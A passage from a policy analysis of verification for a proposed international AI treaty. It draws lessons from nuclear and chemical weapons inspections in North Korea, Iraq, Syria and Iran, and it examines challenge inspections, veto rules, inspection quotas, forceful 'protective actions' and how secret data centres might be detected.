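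These investigations relied heavily on American help. UNSCOM knew that the United States was providing equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraqi security services. The United States also ran a separate operation without UNSCOM's knowledge. Gellman (1999) revealed in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that American intelligence services had placed agents and spying equipment in UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, technicians hid antennas inside equipment they installed for the inspectors. The antennas picked up messages between commanders and their units, which were unrelated to banned weapons.

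Other reports claimed that intelligence obtained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Arms Control Today judged that these reports might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility.

The spying was only one reason UNSCOM failed. The inspectors left just before the December bombing, weeks before the first of these reports appeared. Iraq had already tried to ban American inspectors in 1997, and Duelfer writes that the Security Council had been growing less united for years. But the revelations seemed to confirm what Iraq had always claimed, and they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, and its successor's inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002.

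### Iraq, 2002–03

UNSCOM's successor was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments. Blix wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security wanted to let inspectors share some findings with governments, because these can help a government judge whether its sources are reliable or prosecute a company for illegal exports. But it wanted to forbid governments to use inspections for separate spying missions.

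UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Intelligence services suggested about three dozen of those sites. Inspectors found something of interest at only three of the suggested sites, including a scientist's home that held a collection of nuclear documents, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of the three dozen.

If each tip had a one-in-ten chance of being right, like UNSCOM's earlier leads, the probability of 36 failures in a row would have been 0.9^36, or about 2 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Iraq might have moved weapons before the inspectors arrived and the tips may have come from the same bad sources. Even so, the results should have made governments much less confident in their intelligence.

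In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In February, after weeks of requests, the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters that supposedly recorded an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. IAEA staff quickly found errors that anyone could check, including the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic.

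The United States and Britain invaded thirteen days later. They found no weapons of mass destruction, and an American investigation led by Duelfer concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. *Issues from Iraq war* (2005), a speech published by the Instituto Fernando Henrique Cardoso, blamed the error on poor intelligence, political exaggeration and "some pure fabrications". The inspectors had voiced doubts before the war but had no power to stop it.

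Part of the problem was who bore the burden of proof. Ekeus had treated Iraq as guilty until proven innocent, whereas the IAEA was used to trusting its members until it found evidence against them. Ekeus's approach made sense in 1991, when Iraq was plainly lying. But by 2003 Iraq could not prove its innocence, because it had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records.

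### Syria, from 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel had shown the United States photographs of the inside that spring, and both governments believed the building was a nearly complete nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. American officials briefed the IAEA only in April 2008, seven months after the bombing. ElBaradei protested that his inspectors should have had a chance to check the building while it was standing.

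The two governments had reasons to keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson use the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a state suffers when others change their behaviour in response to what it reveals. In their example, the United States had clear signs in 1978 that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons programme but did not make them public. If Israel had told the IAEA about the reactor, Syria might have learned of the disclosure and defended the reactor or rushed to start it up. American officials said they kept silent after the bombing to avoid provoking Syrian retaliation.

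By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of a kind of processed uranium that Syria had not declared. Syria claimed that the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely. It also refused to let the inspectors return. The photographs were consistent with the uranium and the building's design, and in May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

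Israel's secrecy may have helped it destroy the reactor, but that secrecy left the inspectors with far weaker evidence. If the bombing had been a mistake, they might never have been able to prove it.

### Iran, from 2002

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz six months later and found a uranium enrichment plant under construction. Western intelligence services had apparently already been watching the site.

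The United States, Britain and France also waited before revealing a second Iranian enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. They had followed its construction for years but told the IAEA only in September 2009, just after Iran disclosed it. Iran probably did so because it realised that they knew. Inspectors arrived the next month, before Iran had installed any centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The delay did little harm because the plant took years to build.

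Intelligence documents caused more trouble than intelligence about sites. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA a collection of files, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described work on explosives and on fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile. Iran called them forgeries. The Americans would not let the IAEA give Iran copies of many of the files, so Iran could complain that it was unable to answer the charges.

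The IAEA spent years looking for other evidence. It interviewed people who had supplied Iran, examined purchases, and obtained information from more than ten member states. Acton observes that intelligence sharing became more common during this investigation. In 2011 the IAEA judged the information credible overall, and in 2015, ten years after it first saw the files, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. Having more than ten state sources was weaker support than it sounds, because their reports may not have been independent.

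Inspectors settled another dispute faster with physical evidence. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material at a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there about five months later and found particles of processed uranium, even though Iran had already emptied the warehouse.

Those inspections did not prevent a war. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because it had never explained the uranium at the warehouse and other sites. That day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. In November 2026 the IAEA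 still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended the inspectors' "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record kept through visits, cameras and seals. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can now verify how much is left or where it is.

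A second war began in February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replied that the four countries were blaming the victim for what the attackers had caused, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

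The United States is trying to buy information about Iran's nuclear programme that inspectors can't get. AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) describes an offer of cash and relocation for details of facilities, equipment and staff. Iran's foreign minister complained to the UN and the IAEA that the offer could endanger nuclear workers and reduce confidence in inspections, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026). His government has an obvious interest in discouraging informants, but if a hostile government pays for information, officials may come to suspect any employee who talks openly to inspectors.

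### How the cases compare

| Case | Evidence beyond the original tip | What flowed back to suppliers | Speed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Samples of plutonium and waste | No known misuse | 7 months from the first discrepancy to the formal request | Refusal, a weak Council response and a bomb test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Site visits, sales records, documents released after a defection | US spying hidden in UN equipment | Days for some sites, 4 years for biological weapons | Destruction of remaining weapons, then 4 years without UN weapons inspectors |
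| Iraq, 2002–03 | Site visits and public records | UNMOVIC tried to allow none | About a month for the forged letters | Invasion, although inspectors had found no banned weapons programme |
| Syria, from 2007 | Uranium particles | No known misuse | 9 months from the bombing to the visit | Report to the Council, which did nothing |
| Iran, from 2002 | Uranium particles, purchases and interviews | Iran alleges leaks, without public proof | 1 to 6 months for sites, 10 years for documents | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, then war and loss of access |

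Inspectors were most persuasive when much of their case didn't depend on national intelligence. In North Korea, they would have known about the undeclared plutonium without satellite images. The files on Iran's warhead work were much harder to use because the IAEA needed years to find enough other evidence to support them. UNSCOM was in between. It checked tips on the ground, but its best photographs came from an American aircraft, so they did little to reassure anyone who distrusted the United States.

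Control over what information went back to governments mattered most in Iraq, where UNSCOM depended on one government for aircraft, equipment and technicians. Ekeus had tried to protect his independence by accepting advice from any member of the Security Council but instructions only from the Council as a whole. This rule protected him from political pressure but not from antennas he didn't know about.

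Governments did not always respond sensibly to good evidence. The Security Council did little after accurate findings about North Korea and Syria, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after inspectors had cast doubt on the case for war. Inspections were still useful, because inspectors supervised the destruction of large quantities of Iraqi weapons and verified Iran's compliance with the 2015 deal for several years. But they succeeded only while governments had their own reasons to support them.

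### Evidence that computing does not leave behind

An AI agency could not copy the method that worked best in North Korea, because a chip normally carries no record of its past calculations, while plutonium and its waste carry physical evidence of how technicians produced them. Uranium particles can also survive the demolition of a building, but the heavy power cables and cooling pipes left in an emptied secret data centre could just as well have served legal computing.

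Nuclear work is also harder to hide than AI training because it produces waste. Blix told the Security Council that producing each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Training an AI model leaves no such waste, and the chips are easy to move. A cluster of 2,000 H100s fills 250 standard servers of about 130 kilograms each, which two large lorries could carry.

The agency would therefore have to create its own records before anything went wrong. Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic and copies of a model saved during training could reveal a false declaration, much as the plutonium samples did, but these records would exist only at declared sites. At an undeclared site, inspectors would need to arrive while the chips were still there or learn what had happened from people and documents.

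Purchase records are a better parallel. UNSCOM exposed the biological programme partly by asking suppliers how much growth media Iraq had bought. AI chips come from fewer companies, and a state that had imported 50,000 but declared only 40,000 would have to explain the difference. Like the discrepancy over North Korea's plutonium, this evidence would not depend on secret intelligence, though the agency could then use such intelligence to search for the missing chips.

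### Lessons that do carry over

Speed would matter even more for AI. The IAEA formally requested a special inspection in North Korea about seven months after its first doubts. In that time, 2,000 H100s could complete about 36 training runs at MIRI's threshold for a ban. The delay over Fordow was harmless because enrichment plants take years to build and are hard to move. If an intelligence service waited as long to report a secret data centre, inspectors might arrive at an empty building after someone had copied the finished model.

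UNSCOM's hidden antennas are a warning for an agency that plans to put cameras and network taps in data centres. A compromised device could be used to steal the weights of a valuable model as well as military secrets. No single state should supply, install and operate such equipment alone. The agency could let the host's engineers examine a random sample of devices before installation and take others apart afterwards. It should also set written rules on which findings it may share with a state that supplied a tip. Telling the state only whether the tip was correct would help the state judge its source while revealing little else.

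The agency would also need to expect false leads. Even UNSCOM, with weekly flights over a defeated country, was wrong roughly nine times in ten. Inspecting the United States or China on such weak evidence would soon cause a political dispute. Quick checks that don't require entry, such as a new satellite image or a call to the electricity company, would have to do much of what UNSCOM's helicopters did.

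Meeting the burden of proof would be at least as hard as it was for Iraq. A government can show inspectors that its chips are switched off, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a forbidden model. If the agency presumed guilt, it could never clear a state that had once broken the rules and then stopped. It would do better to ask for things a state can demonstrate, such as where its chips are and what they are running now, and to accept some doubt about old copies.

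Iran's experience is also relevant to the military "protective actions" that the MIRI drafts allow. Bombing a data centre could delay a secret project considerably, because the destroyed chips would take a long time to replace. But it could also end inspections across the country, as bombing ended them at Iran's damaged sites. Iran's missing uranium is a limited quantity, whereas the weights of a missing AI model could be copied and running in several places by the time inspectors returned.

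## How would a challenge inspection work?

A challenge inspection would be the agency's main way to get inside a suspected undeclared site. Both MIRI drafts model this power on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a visit to any place in another member's territory. No member has used that right since the convention took effect in 1997.

### From suspicion to arrival

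Article X of both drafts sets out the procedure in a few lines:

1. A member requests an inspection, or the Information Consolidation division gives the Executive Council an analysis that points to a site. Either way, the agency needs "credible information about dangerous AI activities".
2. The council considers the information and decides whether to inspect.
3. If the council approves an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave it.
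4. Inspectors approved by both the host and the requesting member carry out the visit.
5. They tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

No country has to admit more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

The division's role improves on the chemical weapons rules, under which only a member state can request an inspection. If the council can act on the division's analysis, no government has to accuse another openly. But the drafts don't explain who would approve the inspectors for the accusing side if no member had made a request. They also let the host reject inspectors, which could cause endless delay. To prevent this, the agency would have to get each state to accept a long list of inspectors in advance, and the drafts do tell it to maintain such lists.

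Neither draft gives the council a deadline for its decision, and the 24 hours start only after it decides. Even 24 hours is long enough to empty a small site. Suppose the closed smelter in the earlier example holds 2,000 running H100s in 250 servers. If two people need ten minutes to remove a server, ten pairs could empty the building in about four hours. The same crew would need almost nine days to remove 100,000 chips.

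Watching the exits therefore matters more than the deadline. It would have to begin by the time the host learned of the inspection, so the officials would already have to be nearby. Inspectors stationed at declared data centres in the same country could do this. They could stop a lorry full of servers, but not the electronic transfer of a finished model. If the model's weights came to one terabyte, sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take only 13 minutes.

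Surprise also depends on the council's secrecy, and one of its 15 members might warn the host. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the requesting state has to name the country and describe the type of site at once, but it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host receives notice. Negotiators could borrow this rule so that an AI council could vote on the evidence without learning the address.

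### What inspectors could find out

Inspectors would know almost immediately whether they were in a data centre. Scher and colleagues point out that server racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside. They rate inspections as very useful for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 16, whose two or three servers could fit in a cupboard.

The inspectors would next count the chips. If a pair needed five minutes to open a server and record its serial numbers, ten pairs could check all 250 servers at the smelter in about two hours. A site with 100,000 chips would take them more than four days, so they would check a sample. If 1 per cent of the servers there did not match the records, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and would take two and a half hours to check.

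For an undeclared site, this count could be enough to establish a violation, because any covered cluster missing from the register breaks the treaty, whatever its owner used it for. Chemical inspectors rarely have such a simple test, because a plant that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes nerve agents. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries. He thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, but might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly indicated a violation.

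Inspectors would find it much harder to learn what the chips had been doing. They could look for saved models and activity logs, but an operator with 24 hours' notice could erase them. Electricity bills are harder to change. The 2,000 chips would use about 200 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If the building had used only 50 megawatt-hours since the chips arrived, they could not have completed a forbidden run there. If it had used 1,000, they could have completed five, or spent a month answering customers' questions, and the bills alone would not show which.

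Staff might be able to tell inspectors what a physical search would miss. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview people who work at a site, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests doing the same for AI. Interviews would be especially important in a suspected research laboratory, where inspectors might find only ordinary computers.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that they had seen the whole building. For new nuclear plants, the IAEA compares the construction with the design to rule out hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for data centres. At a suspected site, the inspectors would have no verified design, but they could measure the inside and compare it with satellite images, or follow the power cables.

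After running trial chemical inspections at their own government sites, British officials advised inspectors to visit the most suspicious areas first, follow paper trails and not let the use of equipment dominate the inspection, according to Tucker. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host was too helpful. They concluded that a host could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive, though this doesn't settle what inspectors may see once inside.

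None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. After a visit, the agency could use cheaper follow-up checks, such as the live video inspections that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for confirming that chips are still where inspectors last saw them. Video inspections would need safeguards against faked video and are weaker than a visit, but they would not count towards the 20 inspections if the treaty counted only visits.

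### Who has to agree?

Treaties differ most in whether an inspection goes ahead unless somebody stops it, or only after enough members approve it. Diplomats call the first a "red light" system and the second a "green light" system.

| System | Decision needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRI draft | 8 of 15 council members approve | Access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | The US and China both approve | Access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |
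| Chemical Weapons Convention | None, but 31 of 41 council members can stop it | Access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
| IAEA special inspection | The state agrees, or the Board of Governors demands access | None |
| IAEA complementary access | None | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours at a site inspectors are already visiting |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 30 of 51 council members approve | Inspectors arrive within 6 days of the request |

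The chemical weapons rules favour the accuser most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so any nine of them could ensure it goes ahead by not doing so.

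Once the inspectors land, the rules favor the accused country much more, because it can dispute the boundary of the site and negotiate over it for days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a guide for American companies, includes a timetable in which the inspection may start 108 hours after the inspectors arrive and end 84 hours later, for a total of eight days. The country also gets at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive, so almost all of a six-day training run could fit between the notice and the time they first get inside.

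The chemical rules on exits would be even less suitable for AI. The host does not have to start recording traffic until 12 hours after the inspectors land, so vehicles could leave unrecorded for a day after the notice. Later the inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not private cars or people. Chemical inspectors can partly make up for these gaps by sampling soil, air and waste. Chips leave no residue to sample, so the MIRI drafts sensibly allow searches of everyone and everything that leaves.

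The IAEA has two powers it can use, special inspections and complementary access. It can request a special inspection if the information a state provides is inadequate, but it needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can call the inspection essential and urgent, and can report continued refusal to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea. Complementary access is quicker. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, inspectors can visit places beyond the usual nuclear facilities without a vote. These visits are routine, so requesting one does not amount to accusing the state. But a state can sometimes offer other evidence instead of access, and states are free not to join the protocol.

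The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses a "green light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead only if the treaty's council votes to approve it. The council would have four days to decide on a request, and inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so nobody knows how the council would vote.

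The first MIRI draft requires 53 per cent of the council to approve an inspection, slightly less than the 59 per cent required by the test ban. The five permanent members of the Security Council always have seats but no vetoes, so eight members could send inspectors to the United States against its will. Unlike the chemical convention, the draft lets the accuser and the accused vote. It also counts an absent or undecided member as a vote against the inspection, whereas under a red light that member would in effect let the inspection proceed.

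Domestic law could delay entry even after a vote. For chemical inspections in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security has separate procedures for inspections with and without the owner's consent. Officials would probably need a warrant to search a private data centre without consent, and a judge might ask for the intelligence that the agency had promised to protect. States would need to pass laws in advance to make a 24-hour deadline realistic.

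### What would a veto leave?

Under the November draft, the council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve every inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself or of an ally. The council could add members, but each would also get a veto.

Challenge inspections would still be useful in other countries, because neither the United States nor China wants a third state to build superintelligence. The two could also trade inspections, each admitting a team in return for sending one. The veto would not affect the continuous monitoring of declared data centres, which the treaty requires anyway, so it would protect only undeclared sites in the two countries most able to build them.

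The other side could treat a veto as evidence of guilt, but the strength of that evidence would depend on how often innocent states also vetoed inspections. In the smelter example, two independent reports raised the probability of a hidden cluster to 67 per cent. Suppose a government hiding a cluster would veto an inspection 95 per cent of the time.

| How often an innocent government would veto | Probability of a hidden cluster after a veto |
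|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 95% | 67% |

A veto would be strong evidence of guilt if innocent governments rarely used it. But a great power might veto every request on principle, to protect military secrets or avoid setting a precedent, and then its vetoes would reveal nothing. The two governments could keep vetoes informative by routinely accepting inspections when they had nothing to hide. An agreement could also require a state that used its veto to offer an alternative, such as electricity records or a visit by inspectors from a country it trusted. The draft does not require an alternative, and a veto would not violate its terms.

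The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would not work in a council of two. If neither the accuser nor the accused could vote, nobody would be left to decide. If only the accused lost its vote, the accuser could order any inspection, up to the limit of 20 a year. That would resemble older American and Soviet arms treaties, which gave each side a fixed number of visits to the other. It would give both powers more assurance than the present draft, but each would have to admit its main rival's inspectors up to 20 times a year. Scher and colleagues evidently doubt that either would give up so much control, and they may be right.

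### Why has nobody requested a chemical inspection?

As of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. There were suspicions, however, and in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its head expressed great concern at the growing number of alleged chemical attacks.

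Tucker gives three reasons for the reluctance. The decision to request an inspection is political, the request might expose intelligence sources, and the accused state might retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without ever requesting an inspection. An inspection that finds nothing can also make a guilty state look innocent.

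The lack of a challenge inspection is hardest to explain in Syria's case. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syrian chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew so much about the sites, a question raised by Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross. One likely reason is that it wanted to punish a chemical attack, which an inspection could not do. Notice of an inspection would also have given Syria time to clean up the sites.

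States have used less confrontational methods than challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and Britain, often at the invitation of the country where an attack took place. Ukraine alleges that Russia has carried out 9,905 chemical attacks since 2022, and it wants a special investigative body instead of a challenge inspection, according to the think tank FDD (2025).

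A chemical attack leaves victims and samples, often outside the attacker's territory, so the victims' government can invite inspectors in. An AI agency could not rely on such invitations, because a secret training run leaves nothing abroad to examine. If parties to an AI agreement avoided challenge inspections, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have, the agency would have no good substitute.

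The ability to carry out challenge inspections also weakens when nobody uses it. The OPCW reports that 51 members have not named an airport or other point of entry for its inspectors, and that 107 have provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors may use. Only 144 of its 193 members offer inspectors visas that meet the convention's standard or let them in without a visa. The OPCW has trouble keeping experienced staff because inspectors normally have to leave after seven years, though it can now rehire some of them. In the fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the airlines could take only ten per flight.

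The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, although it did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons several times after joining the convention. Its effect on other governments is hard to measure because nobody can count the programmes they decided not to start. An AI agency could keep the threat credible by inspecting often from the beginning, including at sites it considered only mildly suspicious, so that governments would not take a request as an insult. A quota of 20 inspections a year leaves plenty of room for this.

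### Three inspections or seven

Quotas have been difficult to negotiate. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect tests in the air, under water and in space, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union.

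The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought such visits were a cover for spying. But in December 1962 he offered two or three a year because he believed American negotiators had hinted that this would be enough. The Americans denied hinting this. They had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven, which President John F. Kennedy thought was about the least the Senate would accept. Khrushchev felt deceived and refused to go higher.

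The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. Compromising on five would not have been enough, because they also had not agreed how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose the sites. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have required inspections, and both continued underground testing for decades.

The number of inspections mattered less than either side supposed. If there had been 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have given them a 3 per cent chance of reaching a particular secret test, and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. Better seismometers would have helped far more than four extra visits, because they could have ruled out most of the earthquakes.

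### Making 20 visits count

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a country has 200 equally suspicious sites, one of which hides a cluster. Inspectors who visited 20 of them at random in a year would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right one. If they chose again at random each year, they would still have a 59 per cent chance of missing it after five years.

Intelligence can greatly change these odds. The table assumes that inspectors first visit every site that an intelligence service has reported, then choose sites for their remaining visits at random. The two services are those from the smelter example, each working alone.

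| Intelligence available | 20 visits | 40 visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| A service that reports 50% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones | 53% | 58% |
| A service that reports 80% of guilty sites and 4% of innocent ones | 81% | 83% |

The weaker service would report about ten innocent sites, and half the time it would also report the guilty one. Inspectors could visit all of these and have nine or ten visits left. Doubling the quota would raise their chance of finding the guilty site by only 5 percentage points, while switching to the better service would raise it by 28. Negotiators should therefore be willing to accept a lower quota in return for better information, such as complete records of chip sales.

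There may be more than 200 suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s. Owners would declare most of the AI clusters among them, but other buildings use as much power. Inspectors visiting 20 sites a year would need almost seven years to cover the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. At 1 megawatt, enough for 1,000 H100s, the possible hiding places include large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges.

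Some visits need not count against the quota. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states arrange inspections by mutual consent, and an innocent owner of a cryptocurrency mine might welcome one. The agency could then save its compulsory visits for owners who refused. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. In many countries, this would be practical only if those visits were exempt from the quota.

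A cheating state could try to waste the quota by making innocent buildings look suspicious, for instance by installing large cooling units on empty warehouses. It might also wait until inspectors had made their twentieth and last visit of the year, and then break the limits until January. The agency should hold back a few visits each year. Under the first draft, a majority of the council could also raise the quota in an emergency, but under the November draft the suspected power could veto the increase.

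### After a refusal or a finding

Neither draft has a special rule for a state that refuses to admit inspectors after the council has approved a visit. The refusal would break Article X, so the council could treat it as a violation without having to prove what was inside. The usual five days for an explanation would then be far too long, and the council should be able to act as soon as the 24 hours expire.

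The council could respond as it would if inspectors had found a violation, with anything from extra monitoring to a recommendation of protective actions. In the November draft, these decisions again need consensus, so the United States or China could veto measures against itself. Under either draft, the council could only call for sanctions, which members would have to impose. The UN could impose binding sanctions only if all five permanent members of the Security Council consented.

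The chemical convention also protects states from false accusations. After each inspection, its council must consider whether the accusing state abused its right to request one, and may make that state pay some of the cost. The MIRI drafts have no such rule. They need one if inspections are to become routine, but it should punish only states that act in bad faith, since intelligence will often be wrong even when a state presents it honestly.

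Penalties have worked slowly in practice. After OPCW investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons, the OPCW's council demanded that it cooperate and declare any it still had, according to HSToday. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the other members suspended its rights. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that efforts failed for a decade until a new government promised full cooperation in 2025. Members restored Syria's rights in 2026, but SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that Syria's duties and the investigations continue. An AI agency could not wait years for a change of government, as the OPCW did with Syria.

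A state might also respond to an inspection by leaving the treaty, as North Korea did. The drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A state determined to leave would probably ignore these requirements. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's declared clusters. The two countries could use these switches to punish a refusal without bombs, but the switches wouldn't affect undeclared chips, and hackers might find a way to use them.

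### Force as a last resort

Article XII is the most contentious part of both drafts. It allows a member that has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence to take protective actions, including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, limit harm to civilians and not occupy territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

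Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against a grave enough threat whatever a treaty contained. They cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges in about 2010 and the bombing of its nuclear sites in 2025. They think an explicit rule deters cheating better than an unspoken one and makes misuse easier to recognise. The threat of force is meant especially for governments that do not believe superintelligence is dangerous and so would not hold back for their own sake.

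Critics can object that the clause is both unlawful and dangerous. Article 51 of the UN Charter, on which it relies, permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a country may also strike first against an imminent attack, but training an AI model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. The clause also covers countries that never joined the treaty and so never agreed not to retaliate. Even a member might break its promise if its territory were bombed, and several of the most likely targets have nuclear weapons.

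The strongest practical objection is that both drafts let a single state judge the evidence and strike, with the council reviewing the action only afterwards. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a majority of the council can condemn an unjustified attack, but under the November draft, the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

The November draft therefore makes it easier to bomb a suspected site in a great power than to inspect it. Under the treaty, China could veto an American request to inspect a building, and the United States could then claim a right to destroy it. Scher and colleagues intend force to be a last resort, but the text does not require anyone to request an inspection first. Negotiators could add that requirement for all but the most urgent cases and specify that an offer of immediate access suspends any strike. An innocent state could then prove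 that the building was empty before anyone attacked it.

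## How likely is it that a secret AI project would be found?

A challenge inspection can expose a secret data centre only if somebody already suspects the right building. The chance of that depends mostly on the project's size. Hiding 100,000 AI chips would be very difficult, but a site with 16 could pass for an ordinary office. Nobody has measured the chance of detection directly, so published estimates rely on satellite surveys, sales data, electricity records and expert judgement.

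### The signs and how they fade

Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a large site. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that each H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts, including power for the rest of the server and the cooling. So 10,000 chips need about 16 megawatts, somewhat more than the usual estimate of 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest sites need transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the work would be visible by satellite.

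Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. That much cooling on such a small building stands out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, so nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

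A single site can train a model without sending much data out, so its network traffic reveals little. A project spread over many sites has to keep exchanging data between them, so inspectors who find one site could follow its traffic to the others.

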